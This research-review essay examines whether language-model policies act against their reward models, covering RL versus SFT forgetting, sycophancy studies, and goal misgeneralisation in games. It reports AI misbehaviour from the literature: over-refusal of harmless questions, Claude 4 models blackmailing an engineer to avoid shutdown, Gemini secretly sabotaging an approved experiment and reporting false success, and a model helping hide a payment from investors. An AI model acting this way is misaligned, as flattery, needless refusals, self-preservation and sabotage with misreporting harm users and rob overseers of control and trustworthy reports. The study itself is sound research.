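Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a mathematical reason. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 60% of the time, a different correct answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer the other 20%. The reward is 1 for either correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. Removing the wrong answer and scaling up the rest gives A 75% and B 25%. Of all the policies that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original:

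$$0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.6} + 0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.2} = \log 1.25 \approx 0.22$$

SFT on demonstrations that always give B would also achieve a perfect score, but with a divergence of $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest of the fully correct policies, even without a KL penalty.

They also found that the divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. In the small experiment, they could work out which correct labels would keep the model closest to its starting point. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So SFT can be just as conservative if its examples are close enough to what the model would already have produced.

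Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. In one of their comparisons, the model that had diverged less forgot more. Their simulations suggest that reinforcement learning starts to cause forgetting when the new task is very different from anything the model already does.

Developers have since begun to drop the KL penalty. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models that GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models were developed without one, and that exact checkers are much harder to exploit than learned reward models. When a policy trained without the penalty acts against its reward model, the penalty cannot be the cause. The starting model still strongly influences the policy, however, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy writes.

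### Preference training with a learned reward

None of this shows that the advantage carries over to learned reward models. Kirk and colleagues found similar generalisation gaps for RLHF and SFT on most of their new inputs. The 2026 comparison by Janiak and colleagues also included DPO, KTO and ORPO, which learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. DPO needs pairs of responses, while KTO needs only a good or bad label for each response. ORPO adds a term favouring the better response to the ordinary SFT objective and uses no reference model.

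DPO and KTO, which don't use reinforcement learning against a reward model, held up best on factuality when the inputs changed. PPO and DPO did best on safety, while ORPO's safety fell sharply on unfamiliar requests. Because DPO was among the best on both measures, whatever helped these policies generalise wasn't specific to PPO.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that SFT generalised worst on factuality, but this depends on the measure. The PPO policy lost 18.7 points between familiar instructions and AlpacaEval, compared with 13.5 for SFT. Averaged over the three unfamiliar test sets, their factuality scores were almost equal, at 71.6% and 70.7%. PPO's large lead over SFT on safety isn't a fair test of the training method, since the SFT model had seen no safety data. The comparison with ORPO is fairer, because ORPO was trained on the same mixture of general and safety data as PPO.

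The judge's verdicts on safety and factuality are fairly trustworthy. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of safety judgements and 77.6% of factuality judgements, but on only 63.2% of conciseness judgements.

### What the theory guarantees

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. They assume that the true reward is available during training, so their result doesn't cover errors in a learned reward model. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, such as how informative or how harmful a response is:

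$$r(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta^*$ their true weights. The policy has the same form as the optimal KL-penalised policy, with learned weights in place of the true ones. $J$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty, over the whole population of prompts from which the $n$ training prompts came. The bound is then

$$J(\text{best policy}) - J(\text{trained policy}) \le \tilde{O}\!\left(n^{-1/2}\right)$$

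where the $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve the bound. For training by gradient ascent, a further term shrinks as the number of steps grows.

The proof assumes coverage, meaning that as the number of training prompts increases, they bring out nearly all the features that matter. Even then, the bound only compares the training prompts with other prompts from the same population, so it doesn't apply to prompts from a different one.

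Li and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that training can recover the true weights exactly, but only if the training prompts cover every direction in the space of features. The policy would then be optimal for any prompt to which the same formula applies, including unfamiliar ones. The researchers point out that real prompts are rarely varied enough.

Suppose the true reward gives informativeness a weight of 2 and harmfulness a weight of −5, but all the training prompts are innocent, so no response to them is harmful. The policy learns the first weight correctly. Nothing in training changes the second, which stays at zero if the policy started as the reference model. Now someone asks for shoplifting tips. The reference model gives tips half the time and refuses half the time. The tips score 1 higher than the refusal on both informativeness and harmfulness, so the true reward is 3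 higher for the refusal. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy would refuse 95% of the time, but the trained policy gives tips 88% of the time. It acts against a perfectly accurate reward on this prompt even though it is optimal on the population of prompts it was trained for.

Hou and colleagues do prove a result for a changed distribution, in a much simplified one-layer network. In their model, a training question contains several clues, each pointing to a different correct answer, while a test question contains only one. Reinforcement learning handles these test questions well, but SFT does so only if its demonstrations used that clue often enough. Every clue in the test also appeared in the training questions, so the theorem doesn't cover cases like the shoplifting example, where something entirely new matters.

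### A better policy can keep old faults

A policy can do better than SFT on new inputs without generalising any better. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes, and largely reproduces, results for simulated robots. On unfamiliar scenes, reinforcement learning succeeded about 75% of the time and SFT about 55%. On familiar scenes, they succeeded 94% and 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning was already 16 points ahead on familiar scenes, so only 4 points of its 20-point lead on unfamiliar ones reflect better generalisation. Its failure rate still rose from 6% on familiar scenes to 25% on unfamiliar ones, and its contradiction rate rose by the same amount if the simulator's test of success is correct.

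Staying close to the starting model can also be a disadvantage. The forgetting studies count any drop in performance on other tasks as a loss, which makes sense when the earlier behaviour was good. Chen, Razin and colleagues started from models already fine-tuned by their developers to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning on arithmetic left their average scores on other tasks, including safety, almost unchanged. If a starting model readily gave shoplifting tips, the same training would probably not change that either. A reward model that correctly scored refusals higher would make no difference unless training included prompts where it could reward refusing.

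Including such prompts may not be enough. Suppose the starting model refuses only once in 1,000 responses, and reinforcement learning draws eight responses per prompt, as Hou and colleagues did. On more than 99% of prompts, none of the eight will be a refusal, so there will be no refusal to reinforce. SFT on a few demonstrations of refusals, followed by reinforcement learning, would probably work better, because SFT tends to pull a policy away from its starting point, which helps when the starting model rarely refuses.

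## When a model misbehaves in a new setting, does its reward model object?

An exact checker shows which answer earns the reward, but with a learned reward model both the bad response and a better one have to be scored, and reports of misbehaviour seldom include those two scores. The evidence is best for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Reward models score the flattering answer higher on a sizeable minority of prompts, and more often when the honest answer is curt. In one case of needless refusal, the training reward model gave the refusals clearly higher scores. The evidence on the blackmail that Anthropic's Claude 4 models committed in test scenarios is only indirect, and it counts mildly against the idea that an accurate reward model would have scored the blackmail below a better response.

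### Flattery and the Claude 2 preference model

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often went along with it, even though they could all name the right poet when asked directly.

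The team also examined the preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had the preference model score several replies to a user who stated one. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive reply scored higher 45% of the time.

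Whether a flattering reply counts as following or contradicting the preference model therefore depends on which correction it is compared with. The explained correction is the fairer comparison because a language model wrote it, while people wrote the bare ones.

Both figures probably overstate how often the preference model would favour ordinary flattery. For each misconception, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 agreeing replies and kept the one that a related preference model scored highest. Few users would see flattery that polished. The "hardest" misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so the preference model may have been unable to recognise them as false.

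In a further test, the researchers started the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The same preference model then picked truthful responses more often. This suggests that ignorance isn't the whole explanation, because the preference model could recognise some truthful answers that its ordinary scores didn't favour.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also sampled 4,096 responses per misconception from a model told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge could find a truthful response about 75% of the time, but the Claude 2 preference model's top pick was truthful only about 25% of the time. So in roughly two thirds of the cases where a truthful response was available, the preference model scored a flattering response above every truthful one. A policy that flattered users in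 those cases would be doing what its reward model favoured.

One result in the paper does hint that a policy can act against its preference model. When the researchers used the preference model to choose among up to 32 ordinary responses from an earlier Claude model, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes about poems less often. But Claude 2 repeated such mistakes more often as it was trained by reinforcement learning with the same preference model. Perhaps the policy learned a habit from its training prompts that the preference model would have scored low on the poem prompts.

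There are other explanations. The two experiments started from different models. Reinforcement learning also optimises harder than choosing among 32 responses, so it may have found flattery that the preference model overrates. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by using the preference model to score Claude 2's actual replies about the poems against corrected versions.

### When a reward model can explain a rise in sycophancy

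Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training against a reward model should make a policy more sycophantic. For a prompt in which the user is wrong, let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over its corrections. The optimal KL-penalised policy then agrees with probability

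$$p^* = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the change:

$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement rises if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$ and falls if $m_1$ is smaller. It barely changes when the reference model almost always agrees or almost always corrects, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero.

If a policy becomes more sycophantic on a prompt where $m_0$ is larger, its reward model's scores on that prompt can't be the reason.

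Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake or to responses that correct it. They used trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections, then scored them with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the proportion was similar for all three models.

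On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, corrections scored at least as high as agreement on average. A policy that agreed with the user on these prompts would generally be acting against a reward model that was right. As predicted, sycophancy under best-of-N sampling rose with N on the prompts where the reward model tended to score agreement higher, and fell on the others.

A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers took both models from another project and don't say whether any of their three reward models was used to train the policy.

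Two overall rates can be enough to show that a policy contradicts its own reward model. Suppose a policy gives in on 98% of questions when challenged, as Claude 1.3 did, and its reward model favours giving in on 40% of them. The policy must then contradict its reward model on at least 58% of the questions. The two figures come from unrelated models, so this isn't an estimate for Claude, but a developer with both a policy and its reward model could easily do the calculation.

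The researchers got the agreeing responses behind the 30% to 40% figure by instructing a model to support the user's view and never correct it. This may have made the responses warmer or more confident, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to that tone.

Average scores can also obscure a few corrections that score very highly. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth scores 3. Agreement then scores higher on average and in 90% of pairs. If the reference model agrees half the time, the optimal policy agrees 55% of the time with a penalty of $\beta = 2$, but only 15% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. Under the weaker penalty, a policy that kept flattering users would be acting against its reward model, even though that model scores agreement higher in most pairs.

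### Raters don't all reward agreement

A common explanation for sycophancy is that human raters like being agreed with, so reward models learn to favour agreement. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this in HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response a rater chose, although no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

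Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with the user is often right. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

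| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement is for agreeing with claims that deserve it. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, the preference is strongest where agreement does the most harm. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena might give a higher score to telling users they were right to be cruel to a friend than to telling them they were wrong, while one trained on Community Alignment might score the second answer slightly higher. A policy that flattered the user could then be acting in line with the first reward model but against the second.

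Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models are more sycophantic when trained on ratings from people who wrote the prompts themselves, because these raters favor answers that match their own misconceptions. Chatbot Arena's result fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

Sycophancy also increases when the input changes after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A reward model trained on conversations without such profiles might give the flattering answers the same scores it would without the profile, or the profile might raise those scores. The researchers graded the answers with a language model and did not test how a reward model would score them.

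### Sycophancy left over from earlier training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most sycophancy is present before preference training begins. They tested three open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after every stage of training. The "Preference" checkpoint is the one after training on comparisons. The tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, or flatters the user when giving personal advice.

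| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Echoes opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
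| Flatters in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It usually left the model about as sycophantic as SFT had made it.

A policy that inherits sycophancy could well be acting against its reward model. The comparisons may have favoured honest corrections, in which case training failed to teach the policy that preference, or they may have been neutral, in which case there was no such preference to learn. The results can't show which happened. These three models learned from comparisons by DPO or a similar method, so they have no separate reward model. To find out, one would have to train a reward model on the same comparisons and use it to score the sycophantic answers.

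Sharma and colleagues faced a similar question with Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. They reason that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have trained it out, but Claude 2 remained sycophantic. This makes it unlikely that the preference model strongly penalised sycophancy on the training prompts, but it could still have had a weak preference for honesty that the policy never learned.

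The largest increase in the table after SFT is hard to attribute to human raters. OLMo 3 echoed opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% of the time after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems does not score political opinions. If such programs supplied all the reward in that stage, the reward neither favoured nor opposed agreeing with someone's politics, and the increase was a side effect.

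### Refusing harmless questions

In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), Lee, Cho and Park describe a case in which the reward model was clearly at fault. They trained LLaMA-2-7B policies to balance competing aims stated in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The reward was a weighted sum of the scores from two reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, both trained on parts of HH-RLHF.

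When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused questions that carried no risk, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness model not used in training gave them low scores. Policies trained by the competing methods in the paper had the same problem.

Lee and colleagues write that the same response "changes sign" between the two reward models. A change of sign alone proves little, because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The average scores are more convincing. As the stated weight on harmlessness increased towards 100%, the second model's average harmlessness score for the same set of questions fell. The policies also became less helpful, even though they were aiming for higher scores from the first model.

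This was reward misspecification, and the policies did what their reward model rewarded. It also happened with hardly any change in the inputs, since the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. The paper doesn't report what share of harmless questions the policies refused.

A likely cause is that the harmlessness model had learned to give helpful responses lower scores. On responses from the SFT model, it ranked pairs in the same order as the helpfulness model only 26% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A refusal is about as unhelpful as a response can be, so the harmlessness model would score it highly whatever the question.

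Whether a policy contradicts its reward depends partly on how the reward's objectives are weighted. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on harmlessness, the policy refuses. With equal weights, it lists deer, turkey and ducks and advises checking local laws. Because the total reward changes with the user's instruction, the same refusal could earn a high reward under one set of weights and a low reward under another.

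### Harmful answers

A reward model that scores refusals higher everywhere will appear to work very well on dangerous requests, where refusing is the right response. When Lee and colleagues ran the same comparison on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests, the conflict between the two harmlessness models disappeared. The training reward model gave refusals the higher score, so a policy that answered a harmful request would usually be choosing the response that its own harmlessness model scored lower.

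But this would be weak evidence that the reward model can tell dangerous requests from innocent ones. A reward model that always scores a refusal above an answer will also be right about every harmful request, and the contradiction rate will equal the policy's rate of harmful answers. To test this, the experimenter has to include innocent questions, like the one about yogurt, and count how often the reward model wrongly scores a refusal higher.

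The policies had also seen requests like the BeaverTails ones in training. Policies sometimes give harmful answers only when a request is oddly worded or in a less common language, and the reward model's scores might not be as reliable for such requests. The reward model's task is easier in one way, because it scores the finished answer, while the policy has to detect the danger before it writes anything. The reward model might therefore still give a low score to plainly dangerous instructions in English after a strange prompt, much as LeVine and colleagues' reward model could still rank summaries after gibberish.

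Rarer languages should be harder for the reward model than oddly worded prompts, because the answer is unfamiliar too. If so, policies should contradict their reward models more often on oddly worded prompts than in rare languages. But this is a guess based on LeVine and colleagues' work on summaries, and Wu and colleagues' reward model did lose accuracy on reworded safety prompts.

To find out whether a policy is acting against its own reward model, researchers need to use that reward model to score each harmful answer and a fixed refusal in the same language. Results from the policy alone can't show which would score higher. Neither can best-of-N sampling if the samples include no refusal, as may have happened in Janiak and colleagues' tests.

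### Blackmail by Claude 4 models

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took drastic actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its own Claude 4 models were among them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
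2. The behaviour was a bad generalisation from other parts of training, such as training for capabilities.
3. Safety training had gaps, so in these scenarios Claude fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text before any feedback.

The first is reward misspecification. The other two attribute the failure to how the policy generalised, and they leave open how the preference model would have scored the blackmail.

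Kutasov and colleagues now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations in which the model didn't use tools to act on its own. The test scenarios read like the start of a thriller, and fiction is full of AIs that behave badly. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI wasn't named Claude. Training an experimental model on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

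They also found that further reinforcement learning made the models better behaved. If the rewards had encouraged blackmail, we would expect it to make them behave worse. But Anthropic has improved its rewards since Claude 4, so this is weaker evidence about the rewards Claude 4 received.

The most direct evidence about the preference model comes from a fine-tuning experiment. The team generated scenarios similar to the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a language model judge, the AI had not done so. The model's average rate of misbehaviour in three test scenarios fell from 22% to 15%. The result was worse when they selected transcripts by the score of the preference model used for RLHF, though they don't give the figure. They believe that the preference model, like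 Claude itself, was "not well calibrated" about appropriate behaviour in this setting.

If they are right, the blackmail isn't a case of a policy acting against an accurate reward model, because a preference model that reliably scored good conduct above blackmail should have been a decent filter. The policy and the preference model may well have shared a blind spot, since both came from the same developer and had learned about safety mainly from chat.

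The experiment doesn't settle the question, however, because the post gives no preference scores for blackmail and a decent alternative in the same situation. A poor filter can also have other causes:

- Scores from different prompts aren't comparable. If the team kept the highest-scoring transcripts overall, they may have selected certain scenarios instead of the best behaviour. The post doesn't say how the selection worked.
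- Even a filter that removes all the bad behaviour may not teach much, as the judge's modest result shows. Adding instructions that led the AI to explain its ethical reasoning, and removing them before training, brought the rate down to about 3%. The preference model might have ranked blackmail last and still picked transcripts with little useful reasoning.

Another of Anthropic's results points towards a failure in the policy. The team took existing reinforcement learning environments for harmlessness, kept the users' requests unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Training in these environments substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agentic tests. So the rewards for ordinary chat requests could already improve conduct once the inputs looked more like an agent's. This suggests that more varied training prompts can help even without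 a better reward model, though it doesn't show that the preference model would have scored a blackmail email correctly.

### Newer failures of agents

Anthropic has since reported much lower rates of blackmail on the original tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was close to zero, but it had trained on similar scenarios and still misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike them. In July 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) described new failures in models from several developers, again in simulations.

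In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and then reported that the run had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment openly. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers searched for failures and adapted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank the models or predict how often they behave this way in real use.

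A reward model might score these two cases quite differently. GPT-5.5 did what the user asked, so a reward model that gives the most weight to helpfulness could easily favour its behaviour. Gemini acted against its instructions, so even a crude reward model should score an honest refusal higher than what Gemini did, provided that its input includes the commands the agent ran. If the input includes only the final message, the reward model will be scoring what looks like a tidy report of a successful experiment.

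The same models sometimes behaved well in these scenarios. In a neighbouring run, GPT-5.5 refused to send investors the misleading figure. The refusal shows that the model could do better, and it is a natural alternative to score against the misleading message. But the conversations in the two runs differ by the time the model chooses, so the scores can't be compared directly. A developer would need to take one conversation up to the moment just before the choice, add each action to it, and score both versions.

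## Can a policy trained on a correct reward end up contradicting it?

It is unclear how Claude 4's preference model would have scored blackmail against a better response. A game's scoring rule and a quiz's answer key are known, so if a policy scores badly on them when it could do better, the problem is in the policy rather than in the reward.

Experiments of this kind show that a policy can contradict a correct reward, in one case on every question that carried a certain label. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, because researchers designed most of them to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their own examples this way. They would like to see studies that vary features which stayed fixed in training and count how often the policy then pursues the wrong goal.

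### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels in which the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

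The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. In training, going right had earned exactly as much reward as collecting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. The reward was just as correct in the test as in training, so an agent that skipped the coin was acting against it.

Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Their agents touched the real coin more often than that, so it seems to have had some influence on them. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score.

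A little variety in the training levels largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues' agents did much better when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. The reward was the same in all these runs, so the original agents did not need a better one.

Variety in training didn't always work so quickly. In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and in testing it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The mice kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

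A policy can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In a game called Keys and Chests, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the test reversed this ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Some surprising choices don't contradict the training reward, because it doesn't determine which choice is right. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to reach lines of any colour, and the agent couldn't have learned that from its training.

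Langosco and colleagues also tried their formal test for whether a policy's behaviour looks purposeful. They applied it to scripted paths on a small grid, because the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 99.99% for one that headed straight for the goal's old position, but only 7% for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The test can distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability, at least when the possible goals are as simple as squares on a grid.

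### The actor and the critic

A PPO agent has two parts. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic predicts how much reward the agent will earn from its current situation onwards:

$$V(s_t) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (0.999 in CoinRun) makes later rewards count slightly less. During training, PPO makes a move more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse.

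Langosco and colleagues looked at the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic, too, had learned a stand-in for the coin.

The critic had learned a different stand-in from the actor's. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the end wall, where the coin had been in training. The researchers built levels in which the agent could walk through that wall. The critic's predictions were highest just to the left of it. If the actor had followed those predictions, it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

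The policy here appears to act against its critic, which is different from a reward model. CoinRun's reward is a line of code that gives 10 points for the coin. The critic predicts how many of those points the agent will get, which depends on what the agent does next. If the agent is about to jump past a coin, an accurate critic should predict no reward from that coin, but an accurate reward model should still score collecting it above skipping it.

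A reward model also usually finishes learning before reinforcement learning starts, whereas the critic learns alongside the actor, from the same levels. (RLHF with PPO uses both a reward model and a critic.) In this experiment, the actor and critic shared most of their network. Still, if two parts of one network can learn different goals from the same experience, a policy and a separately trained reward model presumably can too. Langosco and colleagues add that the actor could fail this way even if the critic had learned to predict reward correctly.

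A learned reward model could have made the same mistake as the agents. If people had compared recordings of CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the end, a reward model trained on their choices might have learned to reward reaching the end rather than getting the coin.

Shah and colleagues give a worked example of such a reward model. An assistant books flights for a user who strongly prefers non-stop flights, prefers cheaper flights, and dislikes flying at night. The assistant learns a weight for each feature from her past choices, then books the flight with the highest weighted total.

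| | Cost | Stops | Night flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's true weights | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| Assistant's learned weights | +1 | −5 | +2 |

She had always picked a non-stop flight over flights with a stop, so both sets of weights fit her past choices perfectly. When several flights are non-stop, the assistant books an expensive one at night. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation, since all the feedback was correct. But the assistant always follows its learned reward, so the fault is in the reward model. The CoinRun result therefore applies to RLHF only where the reward model's training data distinguished the real goal from its proxy and the policy's training didn't.

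### Following a bad guide

An agent can keep acting against its reward even when its input shows the reward falling. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that another DeepMind team had trained to learn by watching others. In a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, the agent had to visit five coloured spheres in the right order, which changed between episodes. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one, and its past rewards were part of its input.

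In training, the agent was often accompanied by a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the right order and disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order. It was not directly rewarded for following the bot, although a separate part of the training taught it to predict where the bot was.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following it and lost reward at each sphere. Ideally, it would have noticed the first penalty and started to explore on its own. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random, so it would have done better with no skills at all. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skills and got stuck.

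The visible penalties probably made no difference because following the partner had never led to penalties in training, so the agent had no chance to learn that a penalty meant it should stop. This is a practical example of Turner's argument that training with a reward need not produce a policy that seeks reward. It also suggests that showing a chatbot its reward model's scores wouldn't necessarily make it act on them unless it had been trained to.

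This agent is better evidence than CoinRun that such failures arise by themselves, because nobody built it to fail. But the researchers chose the anti-expert, and a partner that is always wrong is an extreme test. The team that trained the agent suggested using a wider range of partners in training so that it would learn whom to follow.

Sometimes the policy itself creates the unfamiliar situation. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, agents gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught them. Picking up a shield earned nothing, but a shield destroyed the next monster that attacked. One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always around and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on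 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and didn't have this problem.

### Identical questions under two labels

In experiments with games, it is not entirely clear whether a policy could have done better in the new situation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* removes this doubt by using the same questions in training and testing. The paper's main experiment used the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the experiment described earlier was a variant that used the 27-billion-parameter version.

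The researchers took multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. They invented two personas, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses to answer under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each begins by giving their name, so it is easy to see which persona the model has adopted.

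For 375 questions, the researchers wrote out what each persona would say under each label, which made 1,500 examples. After supervised fine-tuning on these, the model answered as Alice about half of the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label. It then had reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, with a reward for correct answers and none for giving a particular name. Average accuracy over five runs was:

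| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40% | 40% |
| After reinforcement learning on label A | 63% | 0% |

By the end, the model almost always answered as Alice. When the reward is an answer key, the contradiction rate equals the failure rate, which rose from 60% to 100% on label B. The model could still answer these questions, since it did so whenever they carried label A. A model trained on label B instead answered as Bob and refused under label A.

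Accuracy on label A less than doubled, even though Alice's share of the answers doubled. The researchers attribute the smaller increase to measuring accuracy using only the model's most likely output, which magnified small imbalances between the personas. In a preliminary run with ordinary random sampling, accuracy rose from 30% to 60%.

### Why training concentrates on one persona

A short calculation explains the result. Suppose a model is a mixture of fixed personas, where persona $i$ has weight $w_i$ and earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training prompts. The model's average reward is $\bar{R} = \sum_i w_i r_i$. Training adjusts a number $\eta_i$ for each persona, and these numbers set the weights:

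$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

Gradient ascent moves each $\eta_i$ in proportion to its effect on the average reward:

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = \frac{\partial \bar{R}}{\partial \eta_i} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

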